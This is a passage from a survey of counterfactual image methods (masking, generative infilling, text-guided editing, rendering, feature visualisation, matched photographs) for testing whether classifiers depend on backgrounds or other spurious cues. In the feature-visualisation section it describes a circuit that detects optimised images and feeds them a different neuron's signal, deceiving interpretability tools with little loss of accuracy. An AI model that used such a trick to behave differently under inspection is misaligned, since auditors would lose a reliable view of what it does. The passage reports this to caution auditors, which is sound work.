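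The bias would be harder to notice with the bird classifier. Labelling a flatworm "crossword puzzle" is an obvious mistake, but labelling a duck on a black background "landbird" looks like evidence that the classifier relied on the water. It may instead be treating dark surroundings as forest. Repeating the test with several fill colours would help to expose this. Blurring has a different problem, because a blurred lake is still blue. A classifier that relies on the colour of water would give the same answer and appear to ignore the background.

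Vision transformers, a newer type of network, offer a better option because they cut an image into square tiles and process the tiles as a set. An auditor can therefore leave some tiles out instead of painting over them. In Jain and colleagues' tests, a transformer usually kept its original answer or switched to a related one, even with much of the picture missing. Convolutional networks need a value for every pixel, so parts of the image can't be left out. Retraining them on partly blacked-out pictures reduced the bias, but an auditor would then be testing a different classifier.

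### Filling the gap with a generator

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, fill the gap with something plausible instead of a fixed colour. Their method, FIDO, looks for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classifier's answer when a generator redraws all the others. The classifier receives the image

$$\phi(x,z) = z \odot x + (1-z)\odot \hat{x}$$

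where the mask $z$ is 1 for each pixel of the photograph $x$ that stays and 0 for each that goes, $\hat{x}$ is the generator's version, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. FIDO gives every pixel its own probability of staying. It draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, fills the gaps, runs the classifier, and adjusts the probabilities to keep the score high with as few original pixels as possible.

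Chang and colleagues also tried the reverse, looking for the smallest region whose replacement lowers the score. This produced more stray marks. They suspect that lowering the score is too easy because a change can favour any of the 999 other labels, and adversarial examples also exploit this.

They compared six kinds of fill on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, using two measures. The saliency metric draws a box around the chosen pixels and rewards small boxes whose contents the classifier still recognises. Localisation error is how often the box fails to match one that people drew around the object. Lower is better for both:

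| Fill | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The GAN was best on the first measure and worst on the second. Chang and colleagues had not expected the regions FIDO keeps to match the human boxes, because it keeps only what the classifier needs, which may include some of the surroundings. For a fish in a net, it kept part of the net. If it kept patches of water around a duck, that would be a good reason to suspect that the classifier depends on the background.

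Redrawing the whole background is less informative. Suppose a classifier uses only the background, and a generator trained on Waterbirds fills in everything around a duck. The generator will paint water about 95% of the time, because that is what usually surrounds a duck in its training pictures. The classifier's answer will therefore change in only about 5% of the pictures. Chang and colleagues consider it an advantage that generated fills fit the rest of the image, but here that fit hides the classifier's dependence on the background. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) also criticises generative fills for constraining the explanation too strongly.

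Telling the generator what to paint solves this. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) does this on Waterbirds with FLUX.1-Fill, a model that redraws part of a picture from a written description. With the bird masked off, the model paints four new backgrounds for each training picture: an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a forest floor. These pictures are meant for retraining, but an auditor could also use them to measure the effect of the background, by comparing the classifier's outputs on the lake and forest versions. The comparison between the lake and ocean versions would be the placebo.

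### Copying from another photograph

Copying from a real photograph avoids having a generator invent content. Kelly and colleagues do this in a limited way when they transfer brightness values. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) copies whole regions, but in the classifier's internal features rather than in the picture.

They split a convolutional network into an early part that turns an image into a grid of features and a late part that turns the grid into a label. For bird photographs, the grid has 7 by 7 cells. To explain why a photograph shows one species and not another, they take a photograph that the network assigns to the other species and proceed as follows:

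1. They try replacing each of the 49 cells of the first photograph with each of the 49 cells of the second, which makes 2,401 possible swaps.
2. They keep the swap that most increases the probability of the other species.
3. They repeat this with the remaining cells until the predicted species changes.

This took 5.3 swaps on average for species with similar attributes and 7.4 for species chosen at random. The cells the search chose lay inside the bird's outline 97% of the time.

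That is some evidence that this classifier, which distinguishes 200 species, relies mainly on the birds. But it doesn't show that the classifier ignores the background. The search stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes, so it can miss weaker influences. Each cell also summarises a much larger area than the square it represents, so a cell on a duck's back may contain information about the lake behind it.

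The pictures that go with these explanations can also mislead. Goyal and colleagues paste the matching pieces together to show readers what changed, but the classifier never receives the pasted picture. In one case, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires both regions to show the same part of the bird, and chooses among several source photographs.

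To test whether the classifier depends on the background, it is better to paste an entire new background directly into the picture, as in Alavi's exact edits. The result may look odd, such as a duck hovering over a forest path in the wrong light. This matters less than usual on Waterbirds, because the classifier's training pictures are pasted together in the same way.

### Describing the change in words

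Cutting out a bird requires an accurate outline, and some changes have no outline at all. With a text-guided editor, one only has to ask for "a duck in a forest". Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated this kind of test:

1. One model writes a caption for a photograph.
2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or a second object. A filter rejects changes that affect the labelled object.
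3. A diffusion model finds the noise from which it can rebuild the photograph under the old caption, then generates a new image under the changed one. It reuses its own record of which words go with which parts of the picture, to keep the layout.
4. CLIP checks that the image changed in the same direction as the caption.

Prabhu and colleagues applied this to photographs from 15 ImageNet categories in which classifiers often rely on context. The accuracy of the four classifiers they tested fell by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points. As a control, they rebuilt the photographs without changing the captions, and accuracy stayed almost the same.

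The control shows that passing a photograph through the diffusion model does little harm by itself, but not what happens when the model has to redraw a large part of the scene. Compared with the originals, the rebuilt pictures had an FID of 13.6 and the edited ones 55.4, so the edits changed the pictures far more than the control did.

Some edits may also have changed the correct label. Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images and thought the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. If a ResNet-50 had failed on all of the other 5%, that would explain up to 4 of the 5.8 points it lost.

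Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence more than any other kind of edit. However, Prabhu and colleagues averaged the size of these changes regardless of direction, so random changes add up instead of cancelling out. Replacing a background also disturbs more of the picture than changing an adjective does. Background edits received the lowest rating for making the requested change, 3.3 out of 5, partly because some altered the wrong area. An auditor who used LANCE on the bird classifier would have to check that the edit had not changed the duck.

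### Audits with current image editors

Image editors have improved much since 2023, but auditors still need to check their results. *SafetyPairs* (2025) reports that Flux Kontext, a widely used editor, does not always follow its instructions. To check each edit, the paper uses a language model to write about five yes-or-no questions about what should and should not have changed, and another model to answer them from the edited picture. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), editing with Qwen-Image-3.0 succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 pictures, or 87%.

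Backgrounds remain difficult to change in isolation. *CompoSET* (2026) is a set of image pairs that differ in a single respect, made with leading image models and reviewed by people. It leaves out changes of location, weather and lighting because its developers could not control them cleanly. Moving a duck from a lake to a forest, for example, changes the location and usually the light as well. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) explains such side effects more generally by noting that a prompt doesn't specify what causes what, so the model falls back on correlations in its training data.

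Editors also seem biased against unusual combinations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes attempts to generate such pictures, for example an animal in the wrong colour. The share discarded is consistent with this bias, though some pictures were merely ambiguous or poorly drawn. The study also regenerates the pictures that keep their usual colours, so that both sets have the same artificial style. An auditor could similarly compare a generated duck in a forest with a generated duck on a lake, rather than with the original photograph.

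Many of these audits concern vision-language models. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* bases its edits on the model's explanation of its answer. If the explanation for identifying a racket mentions its strings, the image editor replaces them with a solid surface, and the test checks whether the model's new answer and explanation fit the edited image. Of the six models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most consistent, at 60% of tests, and Gemma 3 27B was the least, at 44%.

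Replacing the image editor changed Gemini's score by about one percentage point, while replacing the language model that planned the edits and judged the answers changed it by six to eight. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reported the same pattern with older editors. The check for unwanted changes is quite loose. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels in the target area changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it did. If the target were the background, almost 30% of the bird could change and the edit would still pass.

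Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, use a tighter comparison. They ask 40 vision-language models whether a certain object is in a picture, after erasing the object and leaving the things that usually accompany it. A model's reliance on the scene is

$$R = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{misleading question}) - P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{control question})$$

For instance, they might erase a keyboard from a picture of a desk, then ask the model whether the picture contains a keyboard and, as a control, whether it contains a giraffe. If the model wrongly reports a keyboard 45% of the time and a giraffe 10% of the time (invented figures), its reliance is the difference, 0.35. General damage from the editing largely cancels out because it affects both answers. Traces of the erased keyboard would not cancel out, but placebo edits on two of the models changed the answers only about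 a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

### Rendered scenes

A graphics program can replace the lake behind a bird without changing the bird. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built 3DB, a system for testing classifiers this way. Users load three-dimensional models of objects and choose what to vary, such as the background, camera position or surface texture. The system renders the combinations and records the classifier's answers.

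Leclerc and colleagues placed a coffee mug in 408 environments and tested an ImageNet classifier on it. The classifier was most accurate against skies, fields and mountains, and least accurate indoors and in cities. This is the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on the indoor settings where people usually keep mugs. Clutter is the most likely explanation, since accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose.

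The same problem could affect the bird question, because a forest has far more edges than a lake. A classifier that finds birds harder to recognise against busy backgrounds would do worse on ducks in forests even if it had never learned to associate ducks with water. So besides exact control over the background, the auditor needs plain and busy examples of both land and water, such as a bare field and a choppy sea full of boats.

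Rendering makes it easy to test combinations of changes, such as zoom and background. For example, the classifier usually recognized an orange easily when it filled more of the frame, but not in one sunny mountain scene. Changing only the zoom or only the background would not have revealed this.

The drawback is that the classifier may respond differently to rendered objects than to photographs. On a plain white background, it recognised the rendered mug 13% of the time and the rendered bowl 18%, compared with 42% and 84% for ImageNet photographs of mugs and bowls. But it recognised the rendered baseball more often than photographs of baseballs (100% compared with 66%).

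To see whether the results held outside the program, Leclerc and colleagues modelled a real studio and real objects. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then recreated the scenes in the studio and photographed them. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the rendering in 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to reproduce. All the photographs came from one room, so the check supports the results about position and angle more strongly than those about backgrounds.

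FunnyBirds takes the idea further by generating the whole dataset. Its cartoon-like birds consist of separate parts, and certain parts, such as the beak and wings, determine the species. As Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) describe it in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, one removes a part, renders the bird again, and calculates the part's importance as

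$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's score and $x \setminus S_j$ is the picture without part $j$. The space behind a missing wing shows whatever is really there in the scene, so no one has to choose a fill colour.

Researchers could deliberately make a classifier depend on a lake in these scenes, much as with the copyright tag on faces, and see which counterfactual methods reveal the dependence. The results would help an auditor choose a method, but they wouldn't help judge a classifier trained on photographs, because the classifier tested would be one of cartoon birds.

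### Images optimised from noise

Feature visualization starts from noise and changes the pixels until the score for "waterbird" is as high as possible. If waves appeared around the bird, an auditor would suspect that the classifier depends on the background. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons not to treat this as proof.

Researchers first deceived feature visualisation deliberately by adding a small circuit to an ordinary network. The circuit distinguished photographs from the images that arise during optimisation with 99.5% accuracy. It passed on the signal of a neuron that responds to feathers when the input was a photograph, and of one that responds to doughnuts when the input was an optimised image. The visualisation therefore showed a doughnut, although the altered neuron responded only to feathers in photographs. Altering every neuron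 in the last layer this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered network, the kind most auditors will face. For each category, they compared how strongly each layer's response to the visualization resembled its response to real photographs. On their scale, two photographs of the same category score 1 and two of different categories score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only in the last third. The network can therefore give a visualization a high score for "cat" without processing it much like a photograph of a cat.

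They also prove that the highest and lowest points of a function say very little about the values in between. This is true even of extremely simple classifiers. Let $b$ be 1 for a picture with a waterbird and $w$ be 1 for a picture with water, with values in between for partial resemblance, and compare

$$f_1 = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,w \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2 = 0.1\,b + 0.9\,w$$

Both classifiers give their highest score to a waterbird on water and their lowest to a picture with neither, so a perfect visualization would be the same for both. But for a waterbird in a forest, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. An auditor cannot tell from the visualization which classifier depends on water.

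Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. If a visualization contained waves, that would be a reason to test the effect of the background with one of the other methods.

### Matched real photographs

Real photographs have no editing traces, so an auditor could collect pictures of mallards on lakes and mallards on grass and compare the classifier's scores. But these pictures differ in many other ways. A duck's feet are visible when it walks but hidden when it swims, the photographer may have stood closer to the birds on land, and the light on open water is brighter. Matching the pictures by distance, pose and light removes some of these differences, but the feet would still be visible only in the pictures on grass.

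Changing the scene itself and photographing it again gives a much stronger comparison. SCAM, a dataset that Mohammad and Younis use, contains photographs of objects with a handwritten sticker that names something else, each paired with a clean copy. Models that relied more on digitally pasted text also tended to be misled more by these physical stickers, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but over only nine models.

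A sticker is easy to attach, but a wild duck is hard to photograph in a forest. One could instead photograph a wooden decoy on a pond and then on a woodland path from the same distance. The pictures would come close to an experiment with real light and surroundings, although they would show how the classifier treats decoys rather than live ducks.

### The methods side by side

For the bird classifier, pasting in whole backgrounds is probably the best starting point, because it leaves the bird untouched and the classifier learned from similar composites. The auditor should include swaps of one lake for another as placebos and use equally cluttered backgrounds. An attribute such as age cannot be cut out, so generative or text-guided editing may be the only practical choice, and it becomes more important to check what else changed. The table includes a counterfactual search through a generator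 for comparison.

| Method | Control over what changes | Realism | Strongest claim it supports | Does the classifier use the background? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking or blurring | Exact area, arbitrary fill | Low | Replacing these pixels with this fill changes the score | Unclear, since the fill may cause the change |
| Infilling with a generator | Exact area, but the generator chooses the content unless prompted | Fairly high | The area matters beyond what the rest of the picture predicts; with prompts and placebos, an attribute claim | Without prompts, it may paint the water back; with them, it gives a direct test |
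| Copying from photographs | Exact when copying pixels, less so for feature cells | Real parts, visible joins | An attribute claim, if the copied area differs in one attribute | A direct test, if one copies the whole background |
| Text-guided editing | Loose, so each edit needs checking | High | An attribute claim, after checks and placebos | A useful test, if the bird stays the same |
| Rendering | Exact | Synthetic | An attribute claim about rendered scenes | A direct test, but on rendered birds |
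| Feature visualization | None | Low | A hypothesis | Waves would be a reason to test further |
| Matched photographs | Weak, unless someone restages the scene | Complete | An association across real images; an attribute claim if restaged | Suggestive, since pose and light differ too |
| Counterfactual search through a generator | Loose, because attributes are entangled | High | The pair claim; an attribute claim after separate checks | It may change the bird along with the water |

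## Do the findings hold on real photographs and help people predict the classifier?

An audit with generated images produces a hypothesis, such as "this classifier depends on beards". The hypothesis can help developers decide where to look even if it turns out to be false. It is true only if beards change the classifier's answers on the photographs it will actually receive. Even when a viewer can name what changed in an edited picture, confirming the hypothesis requires evidence beyond the generator's own images.

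### Plates in the grass

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, describe a false alarm caused by generated pictures. To test whether an ImageNet classifier could recognise plates lying in grass, they prompted Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, with "a photo of a plate in the grass". The classifier got only 2% of the resulting pictures right, so it seemed to fail badly when plates were in grass.

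But Stable Diffusion almost always drew empty plates, while the plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. To get plates more like ImageNet's, Vendrow and colleagues used a technique called textual inversion. A text-to-image model turns each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. Textual inversion invents a new word and adjusts only its numbers, $v$, until the model is as good as possible at removing noise from ImageNet's own photographs of plates:

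$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, p_v) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to a photograph, $z_t$ is the noisy result at step $t$, $p_v$ is a prompt such as "a photo of a" followed by the new word, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise. The model's weights stay fixed, so the new word still combines with ordinary phrases like "in the grass".

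| Generated pictures | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, plate in the grass | 2% |
| New word, plate | 90% |
| New word, plate in the grass | 75% |
| New word, empty plate | 6% |

Grass lowered the classifier's accuracy by 15 points, and emptiness lowered it by 84. Vendrow and colleagues then ran a small factorial experiment to confirm that emptiness was the cause, photographing real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass. A few photographs are enough to choose between two explanations whose effects differ this much, but they can't show whether accuracy on real plates in grass would be 60%, 75% or 85%.

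Vendrow and colleagues also tested many ImageNet classifiers on 23 kinds of change, such as snow, dusk or a different colour. Classifiers with higher accuracy on unchanged pictures also did better when the background changed, but this relationship was much weaker when the lighting changed. Both accuracies come from generated pictures, so the comparison doesn't establish that the same pattern holds for photographs. The studio check on 3DB's rendered scenes comes closer to testing whether findings hold on photographs.

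Filtering may also affect the numbers. CLIP discarded pictures in which it did not detect the object or the requested change. This kept 80% of the pictures with grass but only 30% of those with a person. If CLIP and the classifier tend to fail on the same pictures, the filter removes some of the classifier's failures and makes the change look less harmful than it is.

Real photographs alone would not have prevented the original mistake. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, nearly all the plates in the results were empty too.

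### From edited mug shots to real ones

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, took features that people had named in edited pictures and measured them in thousands of real photographs. They trained a network to predict, from a mug shot alone, whether a judge in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, would jail the person before trial. Judges jailed 23.3% of defendants overall. The rate was 20.4 percentage points higher for the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions than for the quarter with the lowest.

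To find out what in the face the network was responding to, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a GAN on mug shots and moved through its codes to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail. In one example, the prediction went from 13% to 41%.
2. They showed 54 people 50 pairs of edited faces each, and asked which face had the higher prediction. The participants learned the right answer after each guess. They started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs.
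3. They asked the participants to describe the difference. Nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked.
4. They had 343 other people rate 32,881 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale.
5. They retrained the network on pairs of jailed and released people with equal grooming ratings, so that new edits would leave grooming alone. About 22% of the comments on these edits concerned how heavy or full the face was, and raters then scored real mug shots for that as well.

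Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders describe the pictures, because researchers who interpret their own pictures may see what they expect to see. The two also tested the procedure on a network that predicts age, where they knew what the answer should be. Participants picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

The ratings of real mug shots allow a test that the edited faces can't provide. The table gives the change in the chance of jail, in percentage points, when a rating rises by one standard deviation (about one point on the scale):

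| Feature | Network's prediction | Judges' decisions | Judges' decisions, other factors held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-groomed | −1.7 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Heavy-faced | −2.2 | −2.8 | −2.6 |

The other factors include sex, age, race, skin tone, ratings of traits such as trustworthiness, and the other feature in the table. With these held fixed, the link between grooming and judges' decisions is half as large and significant only at the 10% level. The link for heavy faces hardly changes.

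This test could have refuted both hypotheses. If the participants had only imagined a difference in grooming, the ratings would have been unrelated to the network's predictions. But the test is not fully independent of the generator, because the GAN was trained on mug shots taken in the same county.

Suppose that the network responded only to harsh lighting, and that police usually photographed dishevelled people at night under a harsh lamp. The GAN would tend to change lighting and grooming together. Viewers might well name the grooming, since people notice faces more than lighting. Ratings of grooming in real mug shots would then correlate with the network's predictions, because dishevelled people were usually photographed in harsh light. The hypothesis would pass both checks even though grooming had no effect on the predictions. Detecting the mistake would require photographs of well-groomed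 people under a harsh lamp, or of dishevelled people under a soft one.

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing causes is beyond the scope of their article, but they offer some evidence. Raters scored the mug shots for signs of drug problems, mental illness and poverty, and controlling for these scores did not remove the correlations. In a further experiment, participants acted as judges and saw a criminal record next to a mug shot, which the researchers had randomly edited to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. They were more likely to jail people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the edits were randomly assigned, the criminal record can't explain this result, but side effects of the edits could. Ludwig and Mullainathan noticed that some edits meant to hold grooming fixed still changed it slightly, and perhaps age too.

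The hypotheses were largely unfamiliar to people in the field. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff members of a public defender's office and a legal aid society what sways judges, nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. After looking at pairs of mug shots, the staff did discuss appearance, but only a few comments were about grooming and only one was about a heavy face. Being new makes the hypotheses more useful, but not more likely to be true. They also leave most of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained. Grooming, heaviness and all the known features that Ludwig and Mullainathan measured together explain about 27% of it.

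### Hypotheses from medical images

Medical researchers hope to find signs of disease that doctors have overlooked. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues trained StylEx, the GAN that changes one attribute at a time, for eight classification tasks that used photographs of the retina, photographs of the front of the eye, and chest X-rays. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then examined the attributes that affected each classifier most.

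Some of these attributes were signs doctors already knew. Spokes in the lens raised the predicted chance of a cataract, and narrower arteries in the retina raised the predicted chance of high blood pressure. These rediscoveries serve as positive controls, since a method that missed known signs would be unlikely to find new ones. A paler eyelid edge, one of the new attributes, raised the predicted chance of poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel suggested a link to the eyelid's glands, because disease of these glands is more common in people with diabetes.

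Another attribute, thicker eyeliner, raised the predicted chance of low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The panel attributed this to women of reproductive age, who often have low haemoglobin and are more likely to wear makeup. The classifier may well respond to eyeliner, even though eyeliner is not a sign of anaemia. Researchers could test whether it does by photographing the same volunteers with and without eyeliner. To test the hypothesis about eyelids, they would need to measure eyelid colour and blood sugar in new patients.

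The panel's explanations deserve more caution than the attributes. In one case, higher collarbones on an X-ray lowered the predicted chance that the patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because collarbones appear higher on X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, and Black patients in the United States are hospitalized more often. They then proposed that the cause was the dataset, in which white patients made up a larger share of the bedside X-rays than of the others.

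That may be right, but an expert panel that can explain a result in either direction hasn't yet tested anything. The second explanation does at least predict that collarbone height should matter much less to a classifier trained only on bedside X-rays. Lang and colleagues state that their results are hypotheses and don't establish causes, and they report that the experts could not make sense of some attributes.

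### Medical shortcuts at three strengths

Researchers can check the claim about the classifier more directly if they control how much the classifier relies on a shortcut. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) did this with two chest X-ray datasets, one skin lesion dataset, and CelebA in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, which introduced FastDiME.

FastDiME's edits change the suspected shortcut and are meant to leave the diagnosis unchanged. For example, one test removes a pacemaker from a chest X-ray and checks whether a classifier becomes less confident that the heart is enlarged. A separate network, trained to detect pacemakers, guides the edit, so the edit never uses the audited classifier's gradient and can't be steered toward that classifier's weaknesses. At each step in the later part of the edit, FastDiME also compares its current estimate of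 the finished image with the original and restores the areas that differ least.

Weng and colleagues trained three classifiers for each task, with the shortcut present in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive training cases. At 50%, the shortcut had no relation to the label. The middle columns of the table show how much an edit changed the classifier's confidence on average, whether it rose or fell. The last column shows how far the 100% classifier's AUC fell on unedited test images in which the shortcut was no longer tied to the label. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

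| Label and shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% | Fall in AUC at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Age, smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

In every row, the edits had more effect on the classifiers with the stronger shortcut, as they should if the method works. Comparisons between rows are much less reliable. The classifier for collapsed lungs depended on its shortcut about as much as the age classifier did, measured by the fall in AUC, but the edits changed the collapsed-lung classifier's confidence less than half as much. Perhaps the edits removed chest drains less completely than smiles. An auditor who ranked suspected shortcuts by the size of the effect could easily place the chest drain too low.

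The edits also changed the confidence of the 50% classifiers, by 0.12 for pacemakers when direction is ignored. Most of this is probably random disturbance, because removing or adding a pacemaker changed the 50% classifier's signed average, in which increases and decreases cancel, by no more than 0.02. For the 100% classifier, removing a pacemaker lowered average confidence by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26. Signed averages are therefore a better measure here.

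The real and edited images make up for each other's weaknesses. The fall in AUC was measured without a generator, but as Weng and colleagues point out, it can't separate the effect of pacemakers from that of anything that usually accompanies them, such as text printed on the X-ray. An edit can separate these effects if it changes only the pacemaker, but a generator trained on the same hospital's images could learn to remove signs of heart disease along with the device. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the network that guides the medical edits only on patients with the disease.

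Rahman and colleagues later tested a similar idea in their melanoma audit. Bender and colleagues retrain on the edits, which offers another check.

### Finding a known bias

A correct counterfactual is of little help if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the StylEx study, participants recognised and named the attributes that changed, but nobody asked them which attributes the classifier used. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked participants this question.

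Sixt and colleagues used pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. The position of the legs determines which animal it is. In the training pictures, the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks were also related to the label, while the background colour was not. Because a program drew the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and count how often the classifier's prediction changed.

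Their counterfactuals did not need a separate generator. The classifier was an invertible network, which turns an image into features $z$, scores them with a linear function $w^\top z + b$, and can also turn any list of features back into an image. To make a counterfactual, one moves the features along $w$ and runs the network backwards:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x) + \alpha w)$$

where $\varphi$ is the network and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Kelly and colleagues' objection to explaining one black box with another therefore doesn't apply.

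Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people and kept the answers of 192 who had understood the task. One group saw counterfactuals, a comparison group saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted into columns by the classifier's score, and a third group saw automatically discovered concepts shown as highlighted regions. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. People were right 84.5% of the time with counterfactuals and 80.8% with sorted pictures, a difference that was not significant. The group that saw concepts was right only 32.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

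The averages hide large differences between attributes:

| Attribute | Answers flipped when it alone changed | Amount of change in the counterfactuals | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with sorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.66 | 100% | 86% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.44 | 82% | 59% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.62 | 90% | 93% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.05 | 79% | 96% |

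Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which is hard to see in ordinary pictures. In *Two4Two* (2021), which introduced the animals, only 43% of 30 participants had found a colour bias from examples alone. But counterfactuals also led 12 participants to conclude that the background mattered. They were among 21 who mentioned noticing it change, although measurements from a separate network showed only a very slight change. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons between attributes, though they corrected for the number of tests.

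How much a feature changes in a counterfactual is also a poor guide to how much the classifier depends on it. Block shape changed more than animal colour, although the classifier depended less on shape. Shape corresponded to leg position in most training pictures, which may be why the two changed together. So even without a separate generator, people saw a mixture of features the classifier used and features that occurred with them in the training data.

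### Predicting an intervention

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a single unit, a feature detector inside the network, rather than the classifier's final answer. Participants saw nine example images that strongly activated a unit. They then saw two copies of a new photograph, each with a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels beneath it, and had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

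Someone who understands what drives the unit should be able to tell which square covers it up. People chose correctly 67% of the time with synthetic examples from feature visualization, 66% with real photographs as examples, and 60% with no examples. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have been right 63% of the time. People learned something about the unit from the synthetic images, but no more than they did from ordinary photographs.

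These experiments are several years old and provide little evidence about what people can learn from current diffusion edits. In some newer studies, such as those by Sobieski and colleagues in 2025 and Liedeker and colleagues in 2026, participants give their opinion of the explanations instead of predicting the classifier's output. A person can be very satisfied with an explanation and still predict the classifier badly. Ludwig and Mullainathan's participants did learn to predict a network's output, but their 67% accuracy was on pairs of edited faces, which differ in far fewer ways than two ordinary mug shots.

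Zimmermann and colleagues' design would work for counterfactual images with few changes. One group would study counterfactuals of the blond classifier, another would study real photographs sorted by its score, and a third would get no examples. All three would then predict the classifier's answers on new, unedited photographs. The classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained was right 94.8% of the time on average, so a participant who had learned nothing about it could predict almost all its answers by reporting each person's real hair colour. Only photographs on which the classifier often fails, such as those of blond men with and without beards, could show whether people had learned anything from the counterfactuals.
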